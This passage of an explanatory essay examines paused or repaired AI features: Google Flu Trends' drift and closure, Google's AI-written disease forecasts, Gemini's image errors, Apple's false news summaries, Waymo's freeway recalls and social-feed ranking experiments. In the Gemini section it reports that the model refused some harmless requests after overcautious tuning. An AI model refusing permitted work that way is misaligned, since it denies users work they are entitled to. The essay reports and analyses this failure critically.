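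Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause. Media panics over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 had not produced such an error. The estimates were also far too high a year before the headlines. In the first week of 2012, Flu Trends estimated 2.86% when the CDC's figure was 1.74%, an error of about 65%. Few people noticed because there was little flu that winter.

### How changes to search caused drift

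Google's changes to its search engine may be a better explanation. They would have caused drift, a change in the data a model receives that makes the patterns it learned unreliable. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, so someone who looked up the flu might see a suggested search for treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which could lead people to search for the difference between a cold and the flu.

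Suppose that, when Google trains the model, 2% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness and 200 of every 100,000 searches are about flu. Google then adds search suggestions, and half of the people who search for flu click on one, which runs another flu search. The same amount of illness now produces 300 flu searches instead of 200, so the unchanged model's estimate rises to about 3%.

Google made 86 changes to search in June and July 2012 alone, so the team that maintained Flu Trends would have had trouble following them all. The evidence that these changes caused Flu Trends' errors is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from the flu rose and fell with the errors, as they would if the changes were the cause. But outsiders could not test this on the model itself, because Google never published the model's full list of queries.

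Google kept the complete list of queries secret because publishing it would have let anyone distort the estimates. When The New York Times printed one of the queries in 2008, searches for it rose immediately.

Lampos and colleagues, who had access to Google's data, found another weakness when they rebuilt the model and examined 21 weeks from December 2011 to April 2012 in which its estimates were much too high. The query "rsv", the abbreviation for a different respiratory virus, supplied an average of 24.5% of the signal, more than "flu symptoms" at 17.5%. Because the model added all its queries into one total, it could not reduce the weight of a single misleading query.

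Elastic Net did not completely remove the overfitting. In 2012–13 its most influential queries included "muscle building supplements" and "chemical formula for sugar". In a more elaborate model that Lampos and colleagues tested, the most influential group of queries that winter concerned basketball injuries. This model was more accurate than Elastic Net because basketball searches are a good indicator of the time of year, but it would have tracked a summer pandemic poorly.

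### The October 2013 revision

Google announced a revision in October 2013. eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* quotes Google's explanation that it had used the peak of the 2012–13 season to improve the model. Copeland and colleagues described two larger changes, damping surges caused by news coverage and switching to Elastic Net. But *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014), a later post by an engineer on the team, described the model as retrained "still using the original method", so outsiders cannot be sure what Google changed.

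The revision helped. Lazer and colleagues found that the following season's estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, compared with 100 of 108 before the revision, and that the estimated peak was about 30% above the CDC's. They could not tell whether the model now tracked flu better or simply gave lower numbers. They also had trouble checking Google's work. One file Google had labeled as the 2009 model's estimates contained the original 2008 model's results, and they could find nobody at Google to ask about a similar problem with the 2013 data.

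### A known repair

In March 2014 the same four researchers published the most important comparison in the Flu Trends debate. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance from the CDC's final figure, on weeks they had not used to fit their own models.

| Source of the estimate | Mean absolute error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures and the time of year | 0.311 |
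| Flu Trends, older CDC figures and the time of year | 0.232 |

Flu Trends was less accurate than a simple projection from CDC figures that were at least two weeks old. But adding Flu Trends to that projection reduced its error by a quarter, to less than half the error of Flu Trends alone, so the searches contained useful information.

The combination works because the model's errors were persistent. If its estimate was too high two weeks ago, it was probably still too high. With $F_t$ as the CDC figure for week $t$ and $G_t$ as the Flu Trends estimate, the combined model is

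$$F_t = \alpha + \beta_1 G_t + \beta_2 F_{t-2} + \beta_3 (G_{t-2} - F_{t-2}) + \beta_4 (G_{t-3} - F_{t-3}) + s_t$$

where $s_t$ depends on the week of the year. The terms in brackets are recent errors. Suppose Flu Trends estimates 8% this week and turns out to have been 2 points too high both two and three weeks ago. If errors of this kind usually persist in full, the combined model will lower the estimate to about 6%. It needs no explanation for the error, so it can correct for drift and for news coverage alike.

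Santillana (2014) proposed a model that selects its search queries automatically and updates every week as new CDC figures arrive. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* found that adding Flu Trends data to past flu figures reduced the error in estimates for new weeks by 16.0% to 52.7%.

A model that needs current official figures arguably loses part of its purpose, because Google had hoped to help countries without official flu tracking, where this repair would be impossible. But even the original method needed past official figures for training, which limited the countries Google could cover. In the United States, the CDC published its figures every week during the flu season.

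### ARGO and later reappraisals

Google adopted this kind of repair on October 31, 2014. Stefansen announced that the US model would use CDC figures as the season progressed, as many of the best published methods already did. The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014) presented the change as a response to criticism of the high estimates.

The new version's only season appears in Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, which introduced a rival model in 2015. ARGO, short for "autoregression with Google search data", predicts the current CDC figure $y_t$ from earlier figures and from the search volume $X_{i,t}$ of each query $i$:

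$$y_t = \mu + \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_{t-j} + \sum_i \beta_i X_{i,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

The researchers refit ARGO's weights every week on the previous two years of data, so the model could adapt when people changed how they searched. They also penalized large weights, which set most of them to zero. On average, ARGO kept 14 of 100 candidate queries.

The table shows the mean absolute error of four methods, divided by the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure. A value below 1 means the method was more accurate than repeating that figure.

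| Method | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends as published | 5.028 | 0.891 | 0.770 |
| Recent CDC figures only | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.934 |
| Flu Trends combined with recent CDC figures | 1.016 | 1.034 | 0.839 |
| ARGO | 0.650 | 0.391 | 0.530 |

Flu Trends improved greatly after its worst season. In 2014–15, its error was 23% lower than the error from repeating the latest CDC figure, and it was also more accurate than a model that used only recent CDC figures. Yang and colleagues' model, ARGO, was more accurate still, but they calculated its estimates afterwards, while Google published its own during the season. When the researchers repeated the test with only the CDC figures available at the time, ARGO's accuracy barely changed.

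The combined repair looks worse in the third row than in the March 2014 comparison. Combining the sources would have prevented the failure of 2012–13 but did worse than Flu Trends alone in the next two seasons. This version left out the terms for recent errors. It was also fitted to data from the previous two years, so in 2013–14 it was partly correcting a model that Google had already changed. Sculley and colleagues had warned of this problem: when one model corrects another, improving the first can make the pair worse.

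Later reappraisals found that the worst errors were avoidable. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, trained a correction on CDC and Flu Trends figures from the previous three weeks. It reduced the error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were also closer to the final figures than the CDC's early numbers, which are based on incomplete reports.

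In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) found that Flu Trends was less accurate than a rule that uses only the most recent figure. According to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, their comparison ran from March 2007 to August 2015 and so included all of Google's updates. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the bad years accounted for most of this difference, since Flu Trends beat a similar rule in its last two seasons.

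### The closure

Google closed Flu Trends on August 20, 2015, less than ten months after announcing the repaired model. Google Research's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) said that "instead of maintaining our own website", the company would provide its search data on flu and dengue fever to specialists at Columbia University's school of public health, Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard, and the CDC's influenza division. Past estimates stayed public. Google announced no plan to resume its own estimates, so this was a withdrawal, although the data behind the feature remained in use.

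The statement mentioned neither the errors nor the repair. Google may have wanted to end the bad publicity, or may have decided that disease tracking was a job for specialists. There is little support for the idea that Google had lost control of the model or couldn't improve it, since the repaired version had just had a good season and Lampos and colleagues had published further improvements 17 days before the closure. The public lost little, because the CDC's reports had continued throughout.

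Researchers still use searches to track flu, often with public Google data. Ning, Yang and Kou (2019), in *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, extended ARGO to US regions, with 30% less error than the best alternative they tested. Kandula, Pei and Shaman (2019), in *Improved forecasts of influenza-associated hospitalization rates with Google Search Trends*, used searches to estimate current hospitalization rates. *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* presents a version of ARGO that groups related queries. These models still depend on Google's search engine. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that an abrupt change to it would affect ARGO too, though they expected the model to correct itself quickly.

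### Google's forecasts in 2025–26

In November 2025, Google began a different flu project by entering the CDC's annual forecasting challenge, in which research teams predict how many people will be admitted to hospital with flu. Google Research (2026) reports that the company submitted weekly forecasts for every state, up to four weeks ahead. Google also joined similar efforts for COVID-19 and RSV, the virus whose name had caused errors in Flu Trends.

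An AI system called Empirical Research Assistance wrote the forecasting models. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. A large language model writes a forecasting program, and the system runs it on past data and scores its predictions. A search procedure then chooses which programs the language model should try to improve next, and can return to an earlier program when later versions stop improving. People can also supply ideas from published research or ask the system to combine two existing methods.

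The challenge scores ranges as well as single numbers. A range's score is its width plus a penalty if the true figure falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range of 100 to 200 admissions, the score is 100 if the true figure is 150. It is 300 if the true figure is 210, because the 10 admissions above the range add 20 points each. A team therefore cannot do well by always giving very wide ranges, or by giving narrow ones that are often wrong.

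An early test of the system repeated a problem with Flu Trends, whose results had looked better in hindsight than in live use. Aygün and colleagues reported that the system's COVID-19 forecasts for 2024–25 scored 11% better than the CDC's ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts. But they had made these forecasts after the season, using figures that hospitals had since corrected. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that these corrections accounted for nearly all of the gain. Google's score was 31% better than the ensemble's where the latest figure had changed by more than a quarter, but equal to it where the figure had changed by 1% or less.

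The 2025–26 forecasts avoided this problem because Google submitted them before anyone knew the outcome. In April 2026, Google Research described its forecasts as "at or near the top" of the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19. In May, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) reported in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that a combination of the AI-written models had consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. Bracher and Funk, who had criticized the earlier test, report that this combination topped the leaderboard for all three diseases.

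Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the flu and COVID-19 leaderboards, is a consultant to Google's project and a coauthor of the May paper. These ties matter less than they might because a fixed formula determines the rankings. A larger uncertainty is whether the lead will last. Bracher and Funk point out that the relative performance of forecasting models can change a great deal over time.

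These forecasts come from a new system, not a repaired version of Flu Trends. Flu Trends used one equation to estimate the current share of doctor visits for flu-like illness from search queries. The new system combines many programs to predict hospital admissions in the coming weeks, and Google's description of the project does not mention search queries. Google published Flu Trends on its own website, so bad estimates went straight to the public. It sends the new forecasts to the CDC, which can compare them with those of other teams.

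## Features paused for repair: Gemini's images of people, Apple's news summaries and Waymo's freeway rides

Google closed Flu Trends even though it had a working repair. Companies have switched off other features with a promise to bring them back, and three of these cases show that a feature can return without being fully repaired. A restoration succeeds if the feature does the same job as before without the fault, and if the company has not passed the risk to someone else.

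| Feature | Incident or complaint | Switched off | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | About February 20, 2024 | February 22, 2024 | From August 28, 2024 |
| Apple's news summaries | December 13, 2024 | January 16, 2025, in a test version, and January 27 for everyone | September 15, 2025 |
| Waymo's freeway rides, first pause | May 18, 2026 | May 19, 2026 | Late July 2026 |
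| Waymo's freeway rides, second pause | November 5, 2026 | November 11 in California and by November 17 nationwide | Still off on November 30, 2026 |

### Gemini: a correction that overshot

Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from creating pictures of people three weeks after introducing the feature. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 had received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Others complained that Gemini would not draw white people.

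Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) the day after the pause to explain the errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests.

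The first fault was a side effect of trying to prevent an older one, stereotyping. Image models learn from existing pictures, so without correction they tend, for example, to show mostly white men when someone asks for a chief executive. Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, who had supported blocking the gorilla label in Google Photos, suggested to The Washington Post that Google might have added ethnic terms to users' requests behind the scenes.

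OpenAI had announced a measure with a similar aim for its image model DALL·E 2 in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (2022). It applied when a request described a person without specifying race or gender, as "firefighter" does. Such a rule works well for firefighters, but it would also apply to "a German soldier in 1943", where the historical setting largely determines who should appear. To avoid this mistake, the software has to determine whether the context of a request limits who should be shown. Engineers could list popes, Vikings and other historical subjects, but the list would never be complete.

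The feature was too new for Google to go back to an earlier version, so it switched off all images of people and let Gemini continue to draw landscapes, animals and objects. Four days later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, but it took six months.

### A staged return with a new model

Google brought back images of people with a newer model, Imagen 3. In *New in Gemini: Custom Gems and improved image generation with Imagen 3* (2024), Google's Dave Citron wrote that the company had also improved its test sets and its red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad results. At first only paying customers could create images of people, and only in English. Google did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals or any pictures of minors.

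Starting with a smaller group of users gave Google a chance to find remaining errors before most of the public did. The ban on identifiable individuals guards against fakes and has little to do with historical accuracy. Google later relaxed some of the limits, and by August 2025 even free users could edit photos of themselves with Gemini.

No comparable scandal over historical images seems to have followed, which makes this the most successful of the three restorations. But Google published no before-and-after error rates, and because the model also changed, it is hard to say what fixed the fault. As with Epic's second sepsis model, a repair that comes with a new model is not evidence of fine-grained control.

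The stereotypes that the tuning was meant to prevent have also persisted. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that Nano Banana Pro, a later Google image model, almost always produced a white woman surrounded by Black children when asked for a volunteer helping children in Africa. Google has to avoid both stereotypes and historical inaccuracies, so a test that includes only soldiers and popes would miss the stereotypes.

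### Apple's false headlines

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, condenses several notifications from an app into one short summary. On December 13, 2024, the BBC said it had complained to Apple about a summary of BBC news alerts. The summary falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The rest of the summary, about events in Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

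Other errors were easier to explain, because shortening a headline often means dropping the words that limit its claim. In November, a summary of New York Times alerts reported the arrest of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. In January, a summary of BBC alerts named the darts player Luke Littler as world champion before he had played the final.

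Apple was much slower to act than Google. It first responded in early January by promising clearer labels showing that a summary came from Apple Intelligence. On January 16, almost five weeks after the BBC's complaint, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of the iPhone software. The suspension reached everyone 11 days later. Apple kept summarizing other notifications, but put the summaries in italics and made them easier to turn off. Users still received the news alerts themselves, so they lost very little during the pause.

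News summaries came back with iOS 26 in September 2025. Users could now choose which kinds of apps to include, and Apple put a warning next to the news option that summaries "may change the meaning" of the original headlines.

### Repair or transfer of risk

Apple's warning describes the same fault that had led to the pause. By then the company had updated the language model that runs on its phones, and the summaries may have become more accurate, but it published no error rate. The changes that users could see mostly shifted the risk of errors to them.

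To see what a choice can achieve, suppose 10 million people each receive five news summaries a day and one summary in 1,000 is false. These figures are invented.

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 5 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 50{,}000 \text{ false summaries a day}$$

If only 30% of these people turn the feature back on, the number falls to 15,000. This reduces harm, but each summary is just as likely to be false as before. The company would get the same result by switching the feature off for a random 70% of its customers.

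Apple's approach is defensible because people who choose summaries know what they are getting and can open the original alert if something looks odd. A person who receives 100 alerts a day may sensibly accept an occasional mistake. The italics make it clearer that Apple wrote the summary, which partly addresses the BBC's complaint that its name appeared on a false report.

However, users can accept this risk only for themselves, not on behalf of Mangione or the BBC. Readers are also unlikely to check a summary that sounds plausible, since summaries are meant to save them from reading the original. Apple restored the feature, but there is no good public evidence that the company repaired it.

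### Waymo's first pause

A driverless car that enters a construction zone at speed can kill someone, a far more serious harm than the confusion a false headline causes. Waymo, which like Google belongs to Alphabet, runs robotaxis whose software relies heavily on learned models. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return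 to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reprints a post by a passenger who described the car going through cones and speeding away from police.

Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. If the car did not recognize the closure, it would need better perception. If it recognized the closure and drove in anyway, the repair would be to change how the software weighs dangers.

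A change in that weighting has costs of its own. Suppose a car sees cones and estimates a probability $p$ that the lane ahead is closed. If its software treats entering a closed lane as nine times as bad as slowing down for nothing, the car should slow when

$$9p > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.1$$

If the software treats the two mistakes as equally bad, the car should slow only when $p$ is above 0.5. Lowering this threshold keeps the car out of more closed lanes, but also makes it brake more often for cones left on the shoulder, which other freeway drivers may not expect. Waymo's real software is far more complicated, but it involves the same kind of trade-off.

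The update addressed both causes. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The company began installing the software on June 16 and resuming freeway operations on June 25. Passengers had to wait longer. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return of freeway rides on July 29, so the June date may refer to driving without the public on board.

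Waymo ended the first pause with a specific software repair, largely on its own judgment. It promised only "software improvements" and additional operating procedures in the first version of the recall filing, which NHTSA received on June 17. Waymo did not describe the changes in detail in the filing until July 2, a week after the cars had started returning to freeways.

### The fault returns

The repair did not last through the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The company said none had caused a collision or an injury.

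Two incidents received most of the attention. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

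The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways on November 11. It called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Sataua (2026) notes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that this was Waymo's second nationwide pause of the year.

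The summer update may still have helped. Waymo listed 13 incidents in its first recall filing and 11 in the autumn, but the totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods and the company has not said how many closures its cars passed in each. The rate per closure could have halved if the cars were driving on freeways much more in the second period. The first restoration of freeway rides failed, though, because the fault that had caused the pause came back within months.

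The episode on Interstate 280 also shows how narrow a repair can be. Waymo had improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, this improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A human driver would probably hold back both there and where police are slowing traffic on an open freeway, but engineers cannot assume that a system that has learned to handle the first situation will also handle the second.

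On November 20 Waymo announced two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed with a software update before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that problem, so it is keeping its driverless cars off freeways for now.

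### Narrowing where a system may operate

Waymo could stop freeway rides without stopping its service because regulators and engineers already define the conditions in which an automated car may drive. This "operational design domain" can specify types of road, areas, speeds and weather. In a letter to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo described an expansion of its domain to more of Northern and Southern California, which the DMV had approved in November 2025. A year later, the DMV used the same kind of permission to narrow a domain.

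Waymo still had a large service to fall back on when it paused freeway rides. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Earlier in the year, Waymo had also restricted the conditions under which its cars could operate, after a fault that, according to NHTSA (2026), could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water.

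Narrowing a system's domain resembles an output filter, such as the one in Google Photos, but it restricts the model's inputs. A limit on freeway driving, for example, keeps the model from encountering certain situations.

Waymo and Google both needed a boundary that their software could recognize reliably. Waymo would have lost much less service by banning its cars only from construction zones, but the cars were entering these zones partly because they failed to recognize them. Freeways are on the map, so the cars can avoid them without interpreting cones. Google could not easily block only those requests where a range of people would be wrong, because Gemini had failed to tell them apart from other requests. It therefore blocked all images of people. How much working service a pause removes depends on how closely a reliable boundary fits around the fault.

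Restricting where Waymo's cars drive can also move the danger elsewhere. A Waymo that avoids the freeway may spend longer on streets with pedestrians and cyclists, and some passengers will drive themselves instead. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police. If these advantages also apply on freeways, keeping Waymo off them could cause more injuries than it prevents.

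This is a serious argument against a long pause, but Waymo's figures cover all its driving, and most of its service areas never had freeway rides, so they don't show well how it performs near road workers on a freeway. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo changes its cars and software constantly, so miles from an earlier version may be a poor guide to the current one. The average could also be low even if every car in the fleet shared one dangerous fault. Human drivers make different mistakes, whereas Waymo's cars can repeat the same one, as when seven of them drove between the cones on the same day.

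### Testing whether a feature is ready

A company that pauses a feature, rather than withdrawing it, has to decide whether the fault is gone, which is hard to establish when the fault is rare. Before Waymo's freeway rides resume, the DMV wants proof that the company's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter's account of this condition includes no numerical threshold or deadline.

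Ordinary driving would be a weak test. Waymo had 11 incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. Suppose it now tests equally faulty software with specialists behind the wheel, and does 1% as much freeway driving as it did then. If incidents are independent, the chance of seeing none in 30 days is

$$e^{-0.01 \times 11 \times 30/40} \approx 0.92$$

The software would very probably pass even if it were no better. Incidents cluster because several cars often entered the same closure, which makes a quiet month even more likely.

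Waymo can learn much more by sending test cars to closures. If they pass 300 varied closures without a mistake, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% per closure. But at that rate, a fleet that passes 1,000 closures a week could still enter up to 10 of them. Engineers can add simulations and replays of past incidents, which are easy to repeat but less useful for situations nobody has thought of. For example, a test built around cones in May might not have included a police traffic break in November.

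Google could check a repair to Gemini more easily, because its testers could request thousands of images of historical people in a day and look at the results. Apple could similarly have compared a large sample of summaries with the original headlines. Publishing the results would have let readers see whether Apple had improved the feature or only added a warning.

Bringing a feature back in stages tests the repair again and limits the damage if earlier tests missed something. For this to work, the company has to decide in advance what would make it stop again. Waymo brought its freeway service back gradually, but its cars were still on freeways on November 9, when three more incidents followed the eight it later listed. Waymo had acted within a day of the Bay Area incidents in May, but in November the DMV acted before the company did.

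### Paying for the repair

The companies had stronger reasons to repair these features than many of those they gave up. Google was competing with OpenAI and others to have the best chatbot, and a chatbot that could not draw people was at a disadvantage. Apple had built much of its marketing for the iPhone 16 around Apple Intelligence. By contrast, few customers would choose a photo app because it can label gorillas, and few people used Facebook's Trending list.

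Whether a paused feature returns is an unreliable measure of whether engineers can fix it. A company may restore a valuable feature with its fault only partly fixed, as Waymo did with freeway rides, or leave off one that is easy to repair because hardly anyone misses it. Apple took almost eight months to restore its news summaries, and it was under little pressure to hurry because customers still had the original headlines.

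Waymo has less reason to settle for its fallback, because its business is selling rides and freeways make longer trips much faster. It has continued to test on freeways with paid specialists behind the wheel, even though its service is designed to run without drivers.

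## Feed ranking, which platforms have not switched off

Facebook, Instagram and X use learned models to order the posts in their main feeds, and have kept them on by default despite years of criticism. A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, is an obvious fallback that needs no new engineering, unlike anything available for Waymo's construction-zone problem. The companies have tried it on large groups of users, so there is unusually good evidence about what happens when ranking stops.

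### How a feed scores posts

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes how a small model selects about 500 posts for a user. Other models then predict how the user will respond to each post, and the system sorts the posts by a relevance score. According to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, the core of such a score is typically a weighted sum:

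$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that this user will take action $k$, such as liking or commenting on the post, and $w_k$ is the weight of that action. Real systems often add hundreds more terms.

In 2018 Facebook reorganized its feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the internal point system that measured them. A like earned 1 point, a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. The table uses these points as weights, but its probabilities are invented.

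| Post | Like | Reshare without text | Significant comment | Score if a comment counts 30 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument about immigration | 5% | 2% | 5% | 1.65 | 0.40 |
| Friend's wedding photo | 30% | 1% | 2% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Local news report | 12% | 5% | 1% | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The argument's score of 1.65, for example, is 1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.05. Lowering one weight moves the argument from the top of the feed to the bottom and doesn't require retraining a model.

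But engineers can't limit the change to angry arguments. It also cuts the wedding photo's score by more than half, and it would push down a friend's request for advice, because people answer those in comments.

People who write posts also adapt to the ranking weights. Facebook's researchers reported in 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had gone from 50% negative posts to 80%, and blamed the new algorithm. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

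### Turning ranking off on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter

In February 2018 a Facebook researcher all but switched off feed ranking for 0.05% of users, roughly a million people. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) made the test public, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the main results. Users hid 50% more posts and saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. They interacted less with posts but scrolled for longer in search of something interesting, so they saw more ads and Facebook made more money.

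The extra money may not have lasted. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook document from the same year, possibly about the same test, in which time spent was down 3% after 10 days and still falling when the experiment ended.

A much more careful experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, around the US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, randomly assigned consenting users to the normal feed or a chronological one. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the Facebook sample had more than 20,000 people and the Instagram sample was about as large.

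People with the chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. They saw more political content on both platforms. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, though uncivil posts became less common on Facebook. Political attitudes, including polarization, did not measurably change.

These results do not show that ranking is harmless, or that it normally protects people from bad sources. During the study, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm to slow false claims of voter fraud, so the ranked feed was probably cleaner than usual. Ranking also influenced the chronological feed. As *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out, that feed still contained posts that friends had found through algorithmic recommendations and reshared.

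Twitter ran a longer test, keeping a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, and that the posts they saw were about 8% more likely to be "marginally abusive". An analysis of nearly 2 million accounts, summarized in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones.

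A chronological feed can give people worse posts because it favors whoever posts most. Suppose someone follows 20 friends who each post once a day and four pages that each post 50 times a day. If they read 30 of the 220 posts, on average fewer than three will come from friends. Ranking can correct for this. Platforms usually kept some quality filters and diversity rules in their chronological tests, so the published results might have been worse with all filtering off.

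### Why switching off may not reverse the effects

An experiment on X suggests why the 2020 study found no change in attitudes. The researchers paid 4,965 active US users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). They did not need X's cooperation, because X let users choose between the two feeds. Since 24% of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of switching ranking on as well as off.

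| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The comparison for switching off had about three times as many participants, so sample size does not explain the difference. Neither change affected how participants felt about the opposing party.

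Follow lists probably explain part of the asymmetry. Ranking showed people more posts from political activists, and those who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists. If they had then switched back, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns ranking off keeps the follow list it helped to build. This list is a residue of the kind Frimpong describes, though researchers can count the accounts on it.

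People who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the others in ways the survey did not measure. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits and still found the asymmetry, but they could not adjust for personality. Their results cover only one platform under one owner in 2023.

Researchers have had more success in changing attitudes by reordering posts than by removing ranking. In a 2025 *Science* study, described in The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, researchers altered the X feeds of 1,256 US users during the 2024 election campaign. Users who saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility became less hostile toward the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers in a large field experiment. According to its subtitle, they reduced polarization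 "without Sacrificing Engagement". If results like these hold up outside experiments, companies could reduce hostility more by repairing their rankers than by switching them off.

### Removing individual predictions

Setting a weight to zero switches off one prediction and leaves the rest of the ranking in place. In the spring of 2020, Facebook did this for civic and health posts with "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that removing this boost reduced the spread of false content.

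Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed a wider removal to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. She wrote in a memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz that he was open to testing, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook therefore had a partial repair that tested well, but limited its use to protect engagement.

Switching off a prediction only for civic posts also required a second learned model to recognize them. This classifier missed many civic posts in countries at risk of violence, according to an undated internal document, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*. Facebook staff planned to remove the prediction for every kind of post during a one-month test in most of the highest-risk countries. They considered this easier to defend, because Facebook would be making all posts less viral instead of judging individual ones.

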